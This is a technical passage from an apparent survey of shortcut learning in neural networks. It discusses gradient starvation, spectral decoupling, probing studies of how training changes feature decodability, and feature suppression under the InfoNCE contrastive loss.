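If a tenth of the examples have the rare feature and training stops at 99%, then log 99 is 4.60, a tenth of that is 0.46, and the bound is 61%. Continuing to 99.99% raises the bound only to 72%. If one example in a hundred has the feature, the bounds are 51% and 52%. Tachet des Combes and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for larger starting values of β, which adds a term to the exponent that is small when the initial weights are small.

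Both rarity and starvation contribute to this result. Rarity slows the learning of the rare feature, which then ends early because of the overlap with the common one. If the rare feature occurred only in examples without the common one, it would still get its signal from only a fraction λ of the data, but the exponent in its equation would be zβ, so its updates would stay large until the rare feature was enough to classify those examples.

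A test of the idea on real images used 12,500 photographs each of dogs and cats. The pixels were rescaled so that dog pictures fell in the upper half of the brightness range and cat pictures in the lower half. A convolutional network trained on the altered pictures had 100% accuracy on altered test pictures but only 43.2% on the original ones, worse than guessing.

They conclude that brightness starved features such as whiskers and the animals' outlines. The result is good evidence that the output relied on brightness. They did not measure the gradients or probe the hidden layers, so the result is weaker evidence that the network never learned the other features.

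### Features as directions in a linearised network

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) defined the effect without reference to frequency. Their opening example is two classes of points arranged as a pair of crescents. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several common forms of regularisation did not make it use the vertical coordinate.

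Their theory approximates a very wide network by a linear function of its parameters. This works if the parameters stay close to their initial values. Each training example then has a fixed vector, the gradient of the network's output with respect to all the parameters at the start of training. Pezeshki and colleagues multiply each vector by its example's label, written as +1 or −1, and stack the results into a matrix. Its singular value decomposition, USVᵀ, gives precise meanings to the terms they need:

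- A *feature* is one of the singular directions in V, a direction in the space of parameters.
- The *strength* of feature j is its singular value, sⱼ.
- The entry Uᵢⱼ is the weight of feature j in example i.
- The *response* to feature j is zⱼ = Σᵢ Uᵢⱼmᵢ, where mᵢ is the score on example i, counted as positive if it favours the correct label.

Feature 1 *starves* feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the network's final response to feature 2. In symbols, dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0, where the star means the value at the end of training.

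To find the final response, they add weight decay to the cross-entropy loss. Weight decay is a penalty proportional to the squared size of the parameters, and ρ is its coefficient here. At the minimum, the score on each example is

mᵢ = (1/ρ) Σⱼ Kᵢⱼqⱼ, with K = US²Uᵀ

The entry Kᵢⱼ measures how much learning from example j raises the score on example i. If K is diagonal, each example's score depends only on its own error. Nonzero off-diagonal entries couple the examples, so an example can have a high score, and a small q, because of what the network learned from other examples.

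The theorem covers the smallest case, two examples and two features, with

U = [ √(1 − κ²), −κ ; κ, √(1 − κ²) ]

where the semicolon separates the rows. When κ is zero, each feature belongs to one example. A small positive κ gives each example a little of the other's feature, and the off-diagonal entry of K becomes κ√(1 − κ²)(s₁² − s₂²). The examples are therefore coupled only if they share features and the features differ in strength. Theorem 2 states that if s₁ is greater than s₂, then dz₂*/d(s₁²) is negative, so feature 1 starves feature 2.

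Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the theorem with κ = 0.6 and s₂ = 2, and vary s₁ from 2 to 6. We can calculate the size of the effect by solving the equation for mᵢ with these values and ρ = 1. As s₁ increases, the final response to feature 1 rises from 1.46 to 3.62, and the response to feature 2 falls from 0.21 to 0.16 even though feature 2's own strength has not changed. Over the same range, q falls from 0.26 on both examples to 0.06 on one and 0.09 on the other.

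The proof relies on an approximation for small κ, and its features may not be ones a person would name. In the worked example with a large and a small feature, every row of the matrix is the same vector, (3, 1). The decomposition gives a single feature, a fixed mixture of the two numbers, so the theorem can't describe competition between them. Colour and shape would be separate features in this sense only if they lined up with different singular directions.

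### Spectral decoupling

The theory suggests a remedy, which Pezeshki and colleagues call *spectral decoupling*. It replaces weight decay with a penalty on the scores, also called logits:

L = Σᵢ [ log(1 + exp(−mᵢ)) + (ρ/2)mᵢ² ]

In terms of the parameters, this penalty charges for movement along each singular direction in proportion to sⱼ². That cancels the S² in K, and the condition at the minimum becomes

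mᵢ = qᵢ/ρ

The score on one example no longer depends on the errors on the others. Unlike Theorem 2, this step holds for any amount of coupling.

The same result follows directly from the loss. The penalised loss on an example depends only on that example's score and has a single minimum. With ρ = 0.01, the minimum is at a score of about 3.4, or a probability of 97%. If the network is flexible enough to give every example this score, doing so minimises the total loss, however strong each feature is. Making feature 1 stronger then has no effect on the final response to feature 2.

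A network can reduce the loss on a difficult example by relying even more on a feature it already uses. But this also raises the scores of examples that the network already classifies confidently, which increases the penalty. Learning another feature can reduce the loss on the difficult example without raising those scores.

Penalising the score works only if the features vary separately to some extent. In the worked example, the large and small features always appear together in the same proportion, so the penalty would only make both weights stop growing sooner. A linear model of the brightened dogs and darkened cats would have the same problem if the brightness cue and the animal's shape appeared in the same proportion in every picture.

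### Coloured digits and celebrity faces

Pezeshki and colleagues tested the spectral decoupling penalty on Colored MNIST, which contains handwritten digits labelled by whether they are 5 or above. A quarter of the labels are wrong, which limits a classifier that uses only shape to 75% accuracy. The digit's colour agrees with the label for 90% of the examples in one part of the training data, 80% in another, and only 10% in the test data. A network with standard training scored 23.7% on the test data. Spectral decoupling raised this to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on greyscale digits.

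The penalised network had still learned colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the misleading colour, both networks were 9.4% accurate, so both used colour when nothing else was available. But the penalised network was less confident in these answers, and when a digit was present, its shape could outweigh the colour.

Colour predicts the training labels better than shape does in this dataset, so even an ideal classifier would give colour considerable weight. The standard network's low accuracy is therefore partly due to the change in the test data, and starvation may explain only some of it.

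The second test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the task was to tell blond from dark hair. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images, which makes gender a useful shortcut. A standard ResNet-50 was correct on 94.61% of test images overall but on only 40.35% of those in its worst group, blond men. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst group to 83.24% and lowered overall accuracy to 91.64%. A method that uses group labels during training reached 87.78% on the worst group.

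Both improvements depended on tuning. For Colored MNIST, the researchers tuned every method on the test environment, and they caution that the results show only that the penalty can control which features a network learns. The best setting switched the penalty on after 450 steps, which was also when ordinary overfitting began, so this starting point might be found without test data. For CelebA, they used a variant that pulls the scores towards a target value instead of zero. They tuned the target and the penalty strength separately for each class, choosing the four values that gave the best accuracy on the worst-performing group.

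*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the CelebA comparison and also tuned the standard network's learning rate and weight decay.

| Worst-group accuracy on CelebA | Standard training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Pezeshki and colleagues | 40.35% | 83.24% |
| Puli and colleagues, tuned with group labels | 72.8% | 81.4% |
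| Puli and colleagues, tuned without group labels | 57.5% | 70.3% |

Tuning the standard network reduced the gap from 43 percentage points to about 9. When neither method could use group labels for tuning, spectral decoupling was ahead by about 13 points. These are averages over only two runs, and the standard network's results varied widely between them. But spectral decoupling also improved worst-group accuracy by about 10 points on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds and on a dataset of toxic online comments. It seems to help, though by much less than originally reported on CelebA.

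### Is starvation the reason the penalty works?

Puli and colleagues argue that it isn't, at least in general. Their counterexample is a linear model with 300 inputs. One is a stable feature that always matches the label and has a value of 1 or −1. Another is a shortcut that matches the label 90% of the time and has a value of 10 or −10. The other 298 are random noise. They trained the model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time.

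With standard training, test accuracy was below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the data. The training loss was about 10⁻⁹, so the low accuracy was not due to incomplete training. The model had used the shortcut for the 90% of examples where it worked and memorised the noise in the rest.

Puli and colleagues base their explanation on margins. When a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the solution that gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest weights. The shortcut needs only a tenth of the stable feature's weight to produce the same margin. They prove that if the shortcut is large enough, and there are few enough exceptions and enough noise inputs, this solution depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature.

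This solution also gives the examples very different scores. Spectral decoupling discourages that, and in this task only the stable feature can give every example the same score. With this penalty, test accuracy was 100%. Yet the task violates the assumptions behind Theorem 2. Those assumptions imply that the vectors for different examples are nearly perpendicular, but here any two examples with the same label and shortcut value have a great deal in common. Puli and colleagues designed three other losses that favour equal scores. On CelebA, these losses gave worst-group accuracy between 79.4% and 82.8%, similar to spectral decoupling. The penalty's success is therefore not specific evidence for gradient starvation.

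The two explanations are closer than this suggests. The condition mᵢ = qᵢ/ρ, which Pezeshki and colleagues derived to remove coupling, already implies equal scores. In the worked example with a large and a small feature, gradient descent moves in the direction (3, 1) from the first step, which is also the direction of the solution with the smallest weights for a given score. The margin account is most useful for very long training, because it explains why the imbalance remains when the loss is almost zero. Starvation describes how training reaches that solution. Even in the counterexample, the exceptions to the shortcut have a large q at first, but the 298 noise inputs together respond to this signal far more strongly than the single stable feature does. Memorising the noise then removes the error.

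Penalising the weights instead of the scores does not solve the problem. In a version of the linear task with more noise inputs, Puli and colleagues found that weight decay raised test accuracy to only about 50%, and that stronger weight decay made it worse, because the shortcut is the feature that needs the least weight. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) similarly showed that, in linear models with both causal and shortcut features, penalising squared weights also shrinks the causal features. Penalising absolute weights can keep the shortcut and drop the causal feature entirely if the two are perfectly correlated.

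### Recent evidence on the mechanism

Theorem 2 compares the end points of training for features of different strengths. As Şirin and colleagues point out, Pezeshki and colleagues did not show the gradients shrinking over time. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) comes closer to observing this. It tracks gradient sizes in networks that combine several types of data about linked items, with images as the weaker type. When the images had a direct route to the output, their gradient rose sharply, then faded as the dominant type of data reduced the shared loss. Adding a separate loss kept the image part of the network learning.

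A gradient also fades when a network has finished learning a feature, so the first observation alone would be ambiguous. Learning continued under a separate loss, which suggests that the network had not yet learned everything useful in the images. However, that loss is designed to supply its own gradient, and these measurements come from one dataset.

If a dominant feature starves the others, removing it from the data should let the network learn them. Experiments by Şirin and colleagues on low frequencies in images fit this prediction. Deleting only the lowest frequency component from photographs of ground terrain raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 69% to 76%, averaged over six training configurations. Deleting low frequencies improved accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of architecture and dataset. The two exceptions were vision transformers trained on textiles. Şirin and colleagues examined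 one of these in detail and found that it still relied heavily on low frequencies after the deletion, perhaps because the next-lowest components became dominant.

These results show competition between features, but gradients may not be its only cause. Şirin and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Chiang and colleagues in which optimisers that don't use gradients also preferred simple solutions. On one of the tasks with linear and slab features, the simple solution occupied about a million times as much of the space of possible weights as the complex one. Gradient starvation can't affect an optimiser that doesn't use gradients, so the larger share of weight space occupied by simple solutions must account for part of simplicity bias.

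*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) uses the term "gradient starvation" for a different effect in transformers, which it attributes to unequal curvature. Near a minimum, the loss is steeper in some directions of weight space than in others, and the steep directions, which the paper associates with syntax, dominate the gradient. In this approximation, the error along each principal direction of curvature shrinks independently, so the semantic signal is weak from the start and learning syntax does not weaken it further. Removing the syntactic feature would therefore not strengthen the semantic signal, whereas in the account of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, removing the common feature would strengthen the signal for other features.

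### What starvation can explain about decodability

Both theories predict how the network's output responds to a feature, not whether a probe can decode it. The difference is clearest for Theorem 2, which treats the features as fixed because training barely changes the hidden activations in the limit of a very wide network. Starvation would then affect how the output combines the activations, but a probe would decode the starved feature about as well as it did in the untrained network.

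In the model of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, the hidden weights do change, so starvation can affect what a probe detects. The rare feature's weight β ends up small compared with α, and a probe may have trouble detecting the feature if the activations are noisy or the network has few hidden units. But β′ is always positive, so the weight never falls. A vanishing gradient can't by itself erase a feature, because it leaves the weight unchanged.

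Starvation therefore better explains features that the network never made decodable. In the three-bit task, a narrow network can start using x₁ almost immediately, but it has to build new hidden units to compute the XOR. According to the growth law for u, those units grow slowly at first because they contribute almost nothing to the score. By the time they could grow quickly, x₁ may already have reduced q from 0.5 to 0.01, and with it the signal for building them.

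The experiments with spectral decoupling don't show whether this happened for the shape of the digits or the colour of the hair. Pezeshki and colleagues trained ordinary networks whose hidden activations were free to change, but they measured only the outputs. The penalty may have caused the networks to build hidden features that standard training never builds, or it may have made the output use features that were in the hidden layer all along. Distinguishing these possibilities requires probing the standard network's hidden layers before and after training.

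## What probes show before and after supervised training

Hermann and Lampinen measured lost decodability directly by training networks on images whose features they controlled and probing the same layers before and after training.

### Letters made of letters, and coloured shapes

The experiments used two sets of pictures. Each Navon picture shows a large letter (the shape) made of small copies of a different letter (the texture). The 26 letters give 650 pairs, and each pair appears at five positions, with shape and texture rotated independently by up to 45 degrees. Each Trifeature picture shows one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position. Each combination has 100 versions, which makes 100,000 pictures in all.

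A network learned to name one target feature while the other features varied independently of it. Some values of the other features appeared only in the validation pictures. A network trained on colour, for example, might not see squares, triangles or circles until validation, so it had to recognise colour on unfamiliar shapes. Holding out three values of each feature left 23 letters in Navon and seven values per feature in Trifeature, so chance accuracy was 1/23 (4.3%) for Navon and 1/7 (14.3%) for Trifeature.

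Hermann and Lampinen probed ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older image classifier. In AlexNet, they probed the outputs of the last convolutional layer and the two fully connected layers after it. They had narrowed those two fully connected layers in proportion to the number of classes, to 95 units for Navon and 29 for Trifeature. In ResNet-50, they probed the activations before and after the final averaging over positions in the image.

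Hermann and Lampinen fitted linear probes on pictures with uncorrelated features. For each probe, they tried 36 combinations of learning rate and weight decay and kept the best, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain low accuracy. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it matters that the features were uncorrelated. Park and colleagues overlaid textures on CIFAR-10 photographs and fitted probes for the object on seven fixed representations, six from pretrained networks and one of raw pixels. They then tested the probes on photographs whose texture belonged to a different class from the object. Probes fitted with unrelated textures classified the object correctly 56.9% of the time, compared with 11.4% for probes fitted on the same representations with textures that always matched the object.

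### One target feature

Colour, shape and texture were all decodable from untrained networks. Colour was perfectly decodable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. Shape was less decodable than colour, and texture was the least decodable, in both architectures. On the Navon pictures, probes recovered both letters with more than 60% accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and about 25% from ResNet-50. Accuracy fell through AlexNet's fully connected layers even with random weights, so measuring the effect of training requires comparing each layer with its own untrained version.

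Training raised the decodability of the target feature wherever it was not already perfect. It lowered the decodability of the other features, though it stayed above chance. In AlexNet, these other features remained most decodable in the last convolutional layer and became less decodable in each layer after it. The results were similar for both architectures and both image sets.

Hermann and Lampinen also compared networks by checking which pairs of pictures produced similar activations in each. By this measure, a network trained on one feature was more like an untrained network than like a network trained on a different feature. This fits the probe results, since training on colour or shape makes that feature easier to decode and the other harder.

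Networks trained on photographs show some evidence of the same loss. *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?* (2019) found that the final layer of networks learning to identify people carried less information about age, sex and head angle as training went on.

But training on one task doesn't always reduce the decodability of everything else. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) trained a network to predict the next state of a game. Features such as the player's height and speed were no more decodable than in an untrained network until the researchers added the probe's loss to the training objective. Then even features excluded from that loss became more decodable than in the untrained network. Training also changed decodability little in the drug-design network described earlier, and *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* found molecular size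 and weight marginally more decodable in the untrained copy. Both networks may have lost so little because their outputs depend on many properties of the input.

### Two features that both give the answer

The unused features in those image tasks were irrelevant to the label. To study features that are useful but redundant, Hermann and Lampinen made Trifeature training sets in which two features were perfectly correlated. For example, every triangle was red. Either feature alone was then enough to identify the class.

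| Features that agree with the label | More decodable after training | Where the other fell below its untrained level |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Colour | AlexNet's last convolutional layer and first fully connected layer; ResNet-50 after averaging |
| Shape and texture | Shape | AlexNet's last convolutional layer |

In the first case, colour was almost perfectly decodable and shape much less so. In both cases and both architectures, the feature that was more decodable before training was also more decodable afterwards. This supports using an untrained network to estimate availability, although two pairs of features are a small sample.

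Shape's drop in decodability below its untrained level is harder to explain than colour's lead. If the network had just not used shape, shape would have stayed as decodable as it was before training. Nor can the drop be due to shape being irrelevant to the label, since shape predicted the label perfectly and was redundant only because the network was already using colour.

The order of colour, shape and texture may be specific to these pictures. Hermann and Lampinen cite earlier work in which networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, classified objects by texture more than by shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes that finding, using photographs with shape, texture or colour cues removed.

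The next experiment varied how closely the two features agreed. One feature always determined the label, and the other matched it with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. With ten possible values, 0.1 means no correlation. At 0.5, half of all triangles would be red and the rest would have other colours. Over most of the range, the second feature's decodability stayed at or below its untrained level, and the gap was roughly constant. Hermann and Lampinen had expected decodability to rise with the probability. In AlexNet, the second feature became slightly more decodable than before training only at 0.9.

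This is less surprising because once a network has the feature that determines the label, the second feature adds no information about the label, whether the two agree half the time or nine times in ten. A closely correlated feature could still help early in training, before the network has fully learned the target. This may explain the rise at 0.9, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

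### An easy bit against an exclusive-or

In all these picture tasks, at least one feature predicted the label perfectly. In the 32-bit task, neither feature did, and the harder one was the better predictor. Half of the bits carried the easy feature, and two bits in the other half determined the harder one, an XOR.

To make an example, Hermann and Lampinen chose a label. For each half of the input, they kept that label with a probability equal to the predictivity of that half's feature, and otherwise flipped it. They then filled the half with a random 16-bit string in which the feature had the resulting value. The predictivity of the XOR was always 0.9, while that of the easy feature ranged from 0.5, which is no better than chance, to 1. They trained a five-layer network on 256 such examples.

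When the easy feature was a poor predictor, the network relied on the XOR, which shows it could learn the XOR from 256 examples. As the easy feature became more predictive, the network relied on it more and on the XOR less. The network already preferred the easy feature at 0.8, when it was still less predictive than the XOR.

That preference lowers accuracy. The two features make their errors independently, so an ideal classifier would follow the XOR whenever they disagreed and be right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for following the easy feature. The small training set may be part of the reason for the preference. In the compression account of simplicity bias, using the XOR at this point saves about 0.25 bits per label, or 65 bits over 256 examples. If learning the XOR takes more bits than that, the account implies that the network will use the easy feature, and that a larger training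 set would delay the switch. Hermann and Lampinen trained on 256 examples throughout, so their results don't test this.

Park and colleagues found a similar preference in images. They trained two convolutional networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 photographs with overlaid textures. The object always determined the label, and the texture matched it 75% of the time. When the two conflicted in test pictures, the networks followed the texture 74.7% of the time and the object 8.8%. But networks trained with uninformative textures named the object correctly in 30.5% of such pictures, so object recognition was weak at this stage of training even without a competing cue. These figures also measure which cue the networks relied on, and their hidden layers may have held more information about the object than their outputs reflected.

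### What remained of the exclusive-or

In the binary task, Hermann and Lampinen measured how much the network relied on each feature and also probed its last hidden layer. The easy feature was fairly decodable even when it was useless for predicting the label. The XOR feature was reliably decodable only when the network relied on it.

Since the XOR was at chance before training, a network that used the easy feature never gained it, whereas the picture networks lost decodability that they had at the start. (The easy feature can itself lose decodability during training, as the network learns the XOR.)

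A linear probe might have missed an XOR that the layer encoded nonlinearly. To check, Hermann and Lampinen fitted decoders with a hidden layer of 64 units on 2,048 examples, four times as many as before (*Supplementary Material* for *What shapes feature representations?*). Decoding accuracy for the XOR still dropped sharply as the easy feature became more predictive. The nonlinear decoders did only slightly better than linear ones fitted on the same examples, and their advantage was largest when the easy feature was moderately predictive.

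Probes could still recover individual bits from either half of the input with about 80% accuracy, even when the feature computed from that half did not predict the label. So a layer can retain information about the bits that make up a feature even when the feature itself isn't decodable.

A decoder can read two bits well and still compute their XOR poorly. Suppose it reads each bit with 80% accuracy and makes independent errors. If it knows the XOR rule, its answer is correct when both readings are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A decoder that also has to learn which two bits matter, from 2,048 examples, may do worse. For the parity of four bits, even a decoder that knows the rule would be correct only 56% of the time.

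The control therefore rules out an XOR that a small nonlinear decoder could easily read. The activations may still distinguish inputs with different XORs, and a larger decoder with more data might recover the XOR.

A network trained to output two features can learn both fully even when one accounts for little of the variation in its activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to report one input bit and the parity of four others through separate outputs. It reached perfect test accuracy on both, but the single bit explained far more of the variation in the last hidden layer than the parity did. A plot of the two directions with the most variation showed two clusters determined by that bit alone. Training on the parity first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

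### Why accuracy falls instead of staying level

A vanishing gradient leaves a weight unchanged, so gradient starvation can't explain why shape became less decodable than in a random network.

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, make a related point precise for a very wide network with one hidden layer, after a single step of gradient descent. With two classes labelled y = ±1, the step changes the hidden weights mainly in relation to one direction in the input,

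β = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

which is the average of the n training inputs after weighting each by its label. The new activations are then approximately the original random ones plus a learned part that depends on an input x only through β·x. If two inputs have the same β·x, their learned parts are equal, and the distance between their activations is about the same as before training. A feature unrelated to the label should therefore stay about as decodable as the random weights made it. The loss that Hermann and Lampinen measured must come from something this analysis leaves out, such as further steps or additional layers.

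#### Later layers keep what serves the output

One explanation is that each layer passes on mainly the information the output depends on. If a change of shape alters the score for "red", it causes errors, so training reduces the effect of shape on that score. But this applies only to the directions in the activations that affect the output, and shape could remain decodable from the others.

Several experiments have tested where in the network decodability is lost. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) fitted linear probes at every layer to classify images from a different dataset. In most experiments, accuracy was highest at an intermediate layer and then declined, along with the number of independent directions in which the activations varied. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) gives the likely cause as *neural collapse* in these later layers, in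 which examples of one class converge on nearly the same activations. These results show that later layers discard information, but a decline across layers is not enough to show what training did, because accuracy also fell with depth in AlexNet before any training.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, used an intervention instead. They fine-tuned pretrained image classifiers on data with a shortcut, such as a watermark that nearly always matched the class, and on clean data without it. The shortcut raised the error rate on clean test images. They then trained networks with lower layers that learned from the shortcut data and upper layers that learned from clean data. Any extra error that remained had to come from what the lower layers had forgotten.

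When only the final linear layer learned from clean data, between 12% and 33% of the extra error remained, depending on the architecture and dataset, so most of the error came from how the final layer used the activations. The rest came mainly from the last few blocks of layers, and almost none came from the early layers. This is good causal evidence about where networks forget useful features. But the baseline is a network trained on clean data, so some of what looks like forgetting could be a failure to gain features during fine-tuning.

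#### Narrow layers

A layer with few units has less room for features that the output doesn't need. Hermann and Lampinen left the effect of width to future work, but their results show that narrow layers can't fully explain the lost decodability. Decodability also fell in ResNet-50 and in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which comes before the layers they narrowed. Even the 29-unit layers had enough room in principle. Seven values of a feature need at most six directions to be linearly separable, so colour, shape and texture together need at most 18 directions. Narrowness could still matter, since position and rotation also take up space.

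Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct a convolutional layer's input from its output. They compared trained weights with random ones in 13 networks. Averaged across layers, trained weights preserved less of the input in 10 of the 13, although in three of those the difference was below the 0.01 that the researchers treat as meaningful. AlexNet had the largest drop, 10 percentage points of recoverable variance.

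The best predictor of how much a layer preserved was its width relative to the number of directions in which its input varied. Layers with enough units preserved almost everything at any depth. This is a correlation across existing networks, and the researchers did not vary width alone. In a related result, *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives that, for deep networks without nonlinearities, the ratio of depth to width largely determines how much the variation within each class shrinks.

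Spiridonov and colleagues also copied individual properties of the trained weights into random ones. Copying how rarely each unit was active reduced recoverability in all 13 networks, and in AlexNet this accounted for most of the drop. Copying the relative strengths of the directions that the weights respond to also reduced recoverability in all 13, while copying the directions themselves usually increased it. Training therefore has opposing effects on how much a layer preserves, which may be why decodability falls in some networks and hardly changes in others. However, a reconstruction score gives most weight to whatever varies most, so it isn't a probe for a particular feature.

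#### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight that contributes nothing to the task should eventually vanish. The strength of this effect depends on the optimiser. Hermann and Lampinen used a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.0001, and in the task with one target feature they trained a network for about 4,900 steps. With plain gradient descent, these settings would shrink an unused weight by only about 0.015% over all of training, which is too little to matter.

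But these experiments used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradient separately for each weight. In its usual form, Adam adds the weight decay term to the gradient before rescaling. If the loss had no effect on a weight, the rescaled step would be close to the full learning rate, and a weight of 0.1 could reach zero in about 330 steps. Noise in real gradients would slow this decay, but weight decay could still have erased unused features. Testing this would require repeating the experiments without weight decay.

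In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in about 3,900 training runs. Networks approached neural collapse only with weight decay, and came much closer with Adam than with AdamW, a variant that applies the decay separately from the rescaled gradient. However, in one comparison most of the variation within classes disappeared with either optimizer, falling by 99.5% with Adam and 97.2% with AdamW. Zhao and colleagues did not probe for other features, and a probe can decode a feature from very small differences if unrelated variation has shrunk equally.

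#### Noise in training, and the starting weights

An older theory holds that training discards irrelevant information even without weight decay. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) reported that layers first gain information about the label and later lose information about the input. Spiridonov and colleagues write that other researchers failed to find this loss in some networks, and that the results depend heavily on how one estimates the information.

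In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) measured only the information that a small nonlinear decoder could extract. In their first task, a network received the proportions of red and green in a checkerboard and the colours of two targets, one on the left and one on the right. It had to choose the side whose target matched the checkerboard's main colour. The network needs the main colour to work out the correct side, but can discard it afterwards. After training without any regularisation, the last layer of a small network carried one bit of information about the side and almost none about the colour. An unneeded feature can therefore disappear without weight decay, at least when the last layer has only three units.

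Their second task used a ResNet-18 with 512 units in the layer they measured. They trained the network to report only whether a CIFAR-10 image's class number, out of ten, was odd or even. With batches of up to 128 images and a learning rate of at least 0.05, the trained network kept no more information about the ten classes than the odd-or-even answer implies. With larger batches or a learning rate of 0.01, it kept more. Smaller batches and higher learning rates make training noisier, so this result supports noise as a cause. Noise has the most direct test of the explanations considered here, because the researchers changed the training settings and measured the decodability of an unneeded feature. However, the settings may affect more than noise, and Hermann and Lampinen did not vary them.

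The starting weights also matter. When Kleinman and colleagues trained the checkerboard network first to report the colour and then to report the side, the last layer still carried substantial information about colour at the end. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022) describes how networks that start with small weights compress the input dimensions that a task doesn't need, while those that start with large weights tend to preserve the structure of the input.

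## Feature suppression in contrastive learning

In the supervised experiments, the labels determined which features were useful. Contrastive learning trains an encoder, a network that turns each input into a vector, without needing labels. The encoder learns to produce similar vectors for two altered views of the same example and dissimilar vectors for different examples. For images, the views usually come from random *augmentations*, such as cropping the picture or shifting its colours. Researchers then reuse the encoder for other tasks, often by fitting a linear classifier to its activations. Low decodability is therefore a practical problem, because these classifiers can't use a feature that a linear probe can't find.

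### The InfoNCE loss

Most of the methods below minimise a loss called InfoNCE. It compares one view of an example, the anchor, with a second view of the same example, the positive, and with m views of other examples, the negatives. The encoder gives each view a vector of length one. Let s⁺ be the dot product of the anchor's vector with the positive's, and sᵢ its dot product with the vector of negative i. These similarities lie between −1 and 1, and the loss is

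ℓ = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σᵢ e^(sᵢ/τ)) ]

The fraction is the softmax probability of picking the positive out of all m + 1 candidates, so InfoNCE is cross-entropy with the positive as the correct answer. The numerator grows as the two views of an example move closer together, and the sum in the denominator shrinks as the negatives move away from the anchor. The temperature τ is a positive constant that controls how much small differences in similarity matter.

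With 255 negatives and a temperature of 0.1, an encoder that gives every picture the same vector has a loss of log 256, or 5.55. If the two views of a picture have a similarity of 1 and every negative has a similarity of 0, the loss is 0.01. The loss depends only on the similarities, so the encoder can lower it with any feature that has the same value in both views and a different value in the negatives. A serial number printed on each picture would be enough, and the encoder could then ignore the objects in the pictures.

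A feature with few values reduces the loss less than one with many. If there are ten equally common colours and the encoder represents only colour, about 25 of the 255 negatives match the anchor, and the loss stays near 3.3. The encoder can reduce it further only by using other features. An easy feature is therefore most likely to displace others when it has many values.

### Encoders that lose a feature at no cost

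Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, define feature suppression in terms of the distribution of an encoder's outputs. They assume that n independent features z¹, …, zⁿ generate each input, and that different combinations of values give different inputs. They write μ(·|a) for the distribution of outputs when feature j is fixed at the value a and the other features vary.

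- The encoder *suppresses* feature j if μ(·|a) = μ(·|b) for every pair of values a and b.
- The encoder *distinguishes* feature j if μ(·|a) and μ(·|b) have disjoint supports whenever a and b differ, meaning that the two values never lead to the same output.

Suppression in this sense is a stronger condition than the failure of a linear probe. If red and blue pictures produce the same distribution of outputs, no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can use those outputs to tell red from blue better than chance. If an encoder distinguishes a feature, some classifier can recover it, though a linear one may not. Many trained encoders will neither suppress nor distinguish a feature, because the feature can shift the outputs slightly without separating them.

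Robinson and colleagues prove that both kinds of encoder can reach the lowest possible loss. They let the number of negatives grow without limit, and the loss then splits, apart from constants, into two terms:

(1/2τ) E‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖² + E log E e^(f(x⁺)·f(x⁻)/τ)

Here f(x) is the encoder's output, x and x⁺ are two views of one example, and x⁻ is a random negative. The alignment term on the left is zero when both views give the same output. Wang and Isola proved that the uniformity term on the right is smallest when the outputs are spread evenly over the unit sphere.

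The proof assumes that each feature is drawn uniformly from a sphere of the same dimension as the output, and that augmentation never turns two different examples into the same view. For any feature k, let fₖ be the encoder that outputs the feature's value, zᵏ, and ignores everything else. Two views of an example share the same zᵏ, so the alignment term is zero. The values of zᵏ cover the sphere uniformly, so the uniformity term is at its minimum. Every fₖ is therefore optimal. However, only fⱼ distinguishes feature j. Every other fₖ suppresses it, because zᵏ is independent of zʲ.

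The proof makes the strong assumption that one feature can fill the whole sphere, which a colour with ten values cannot do. It also allows encoders of any complexity. It shows that an encoder can minimise the loss while suppressing a feature, but not that training is likely to find such an encoder.

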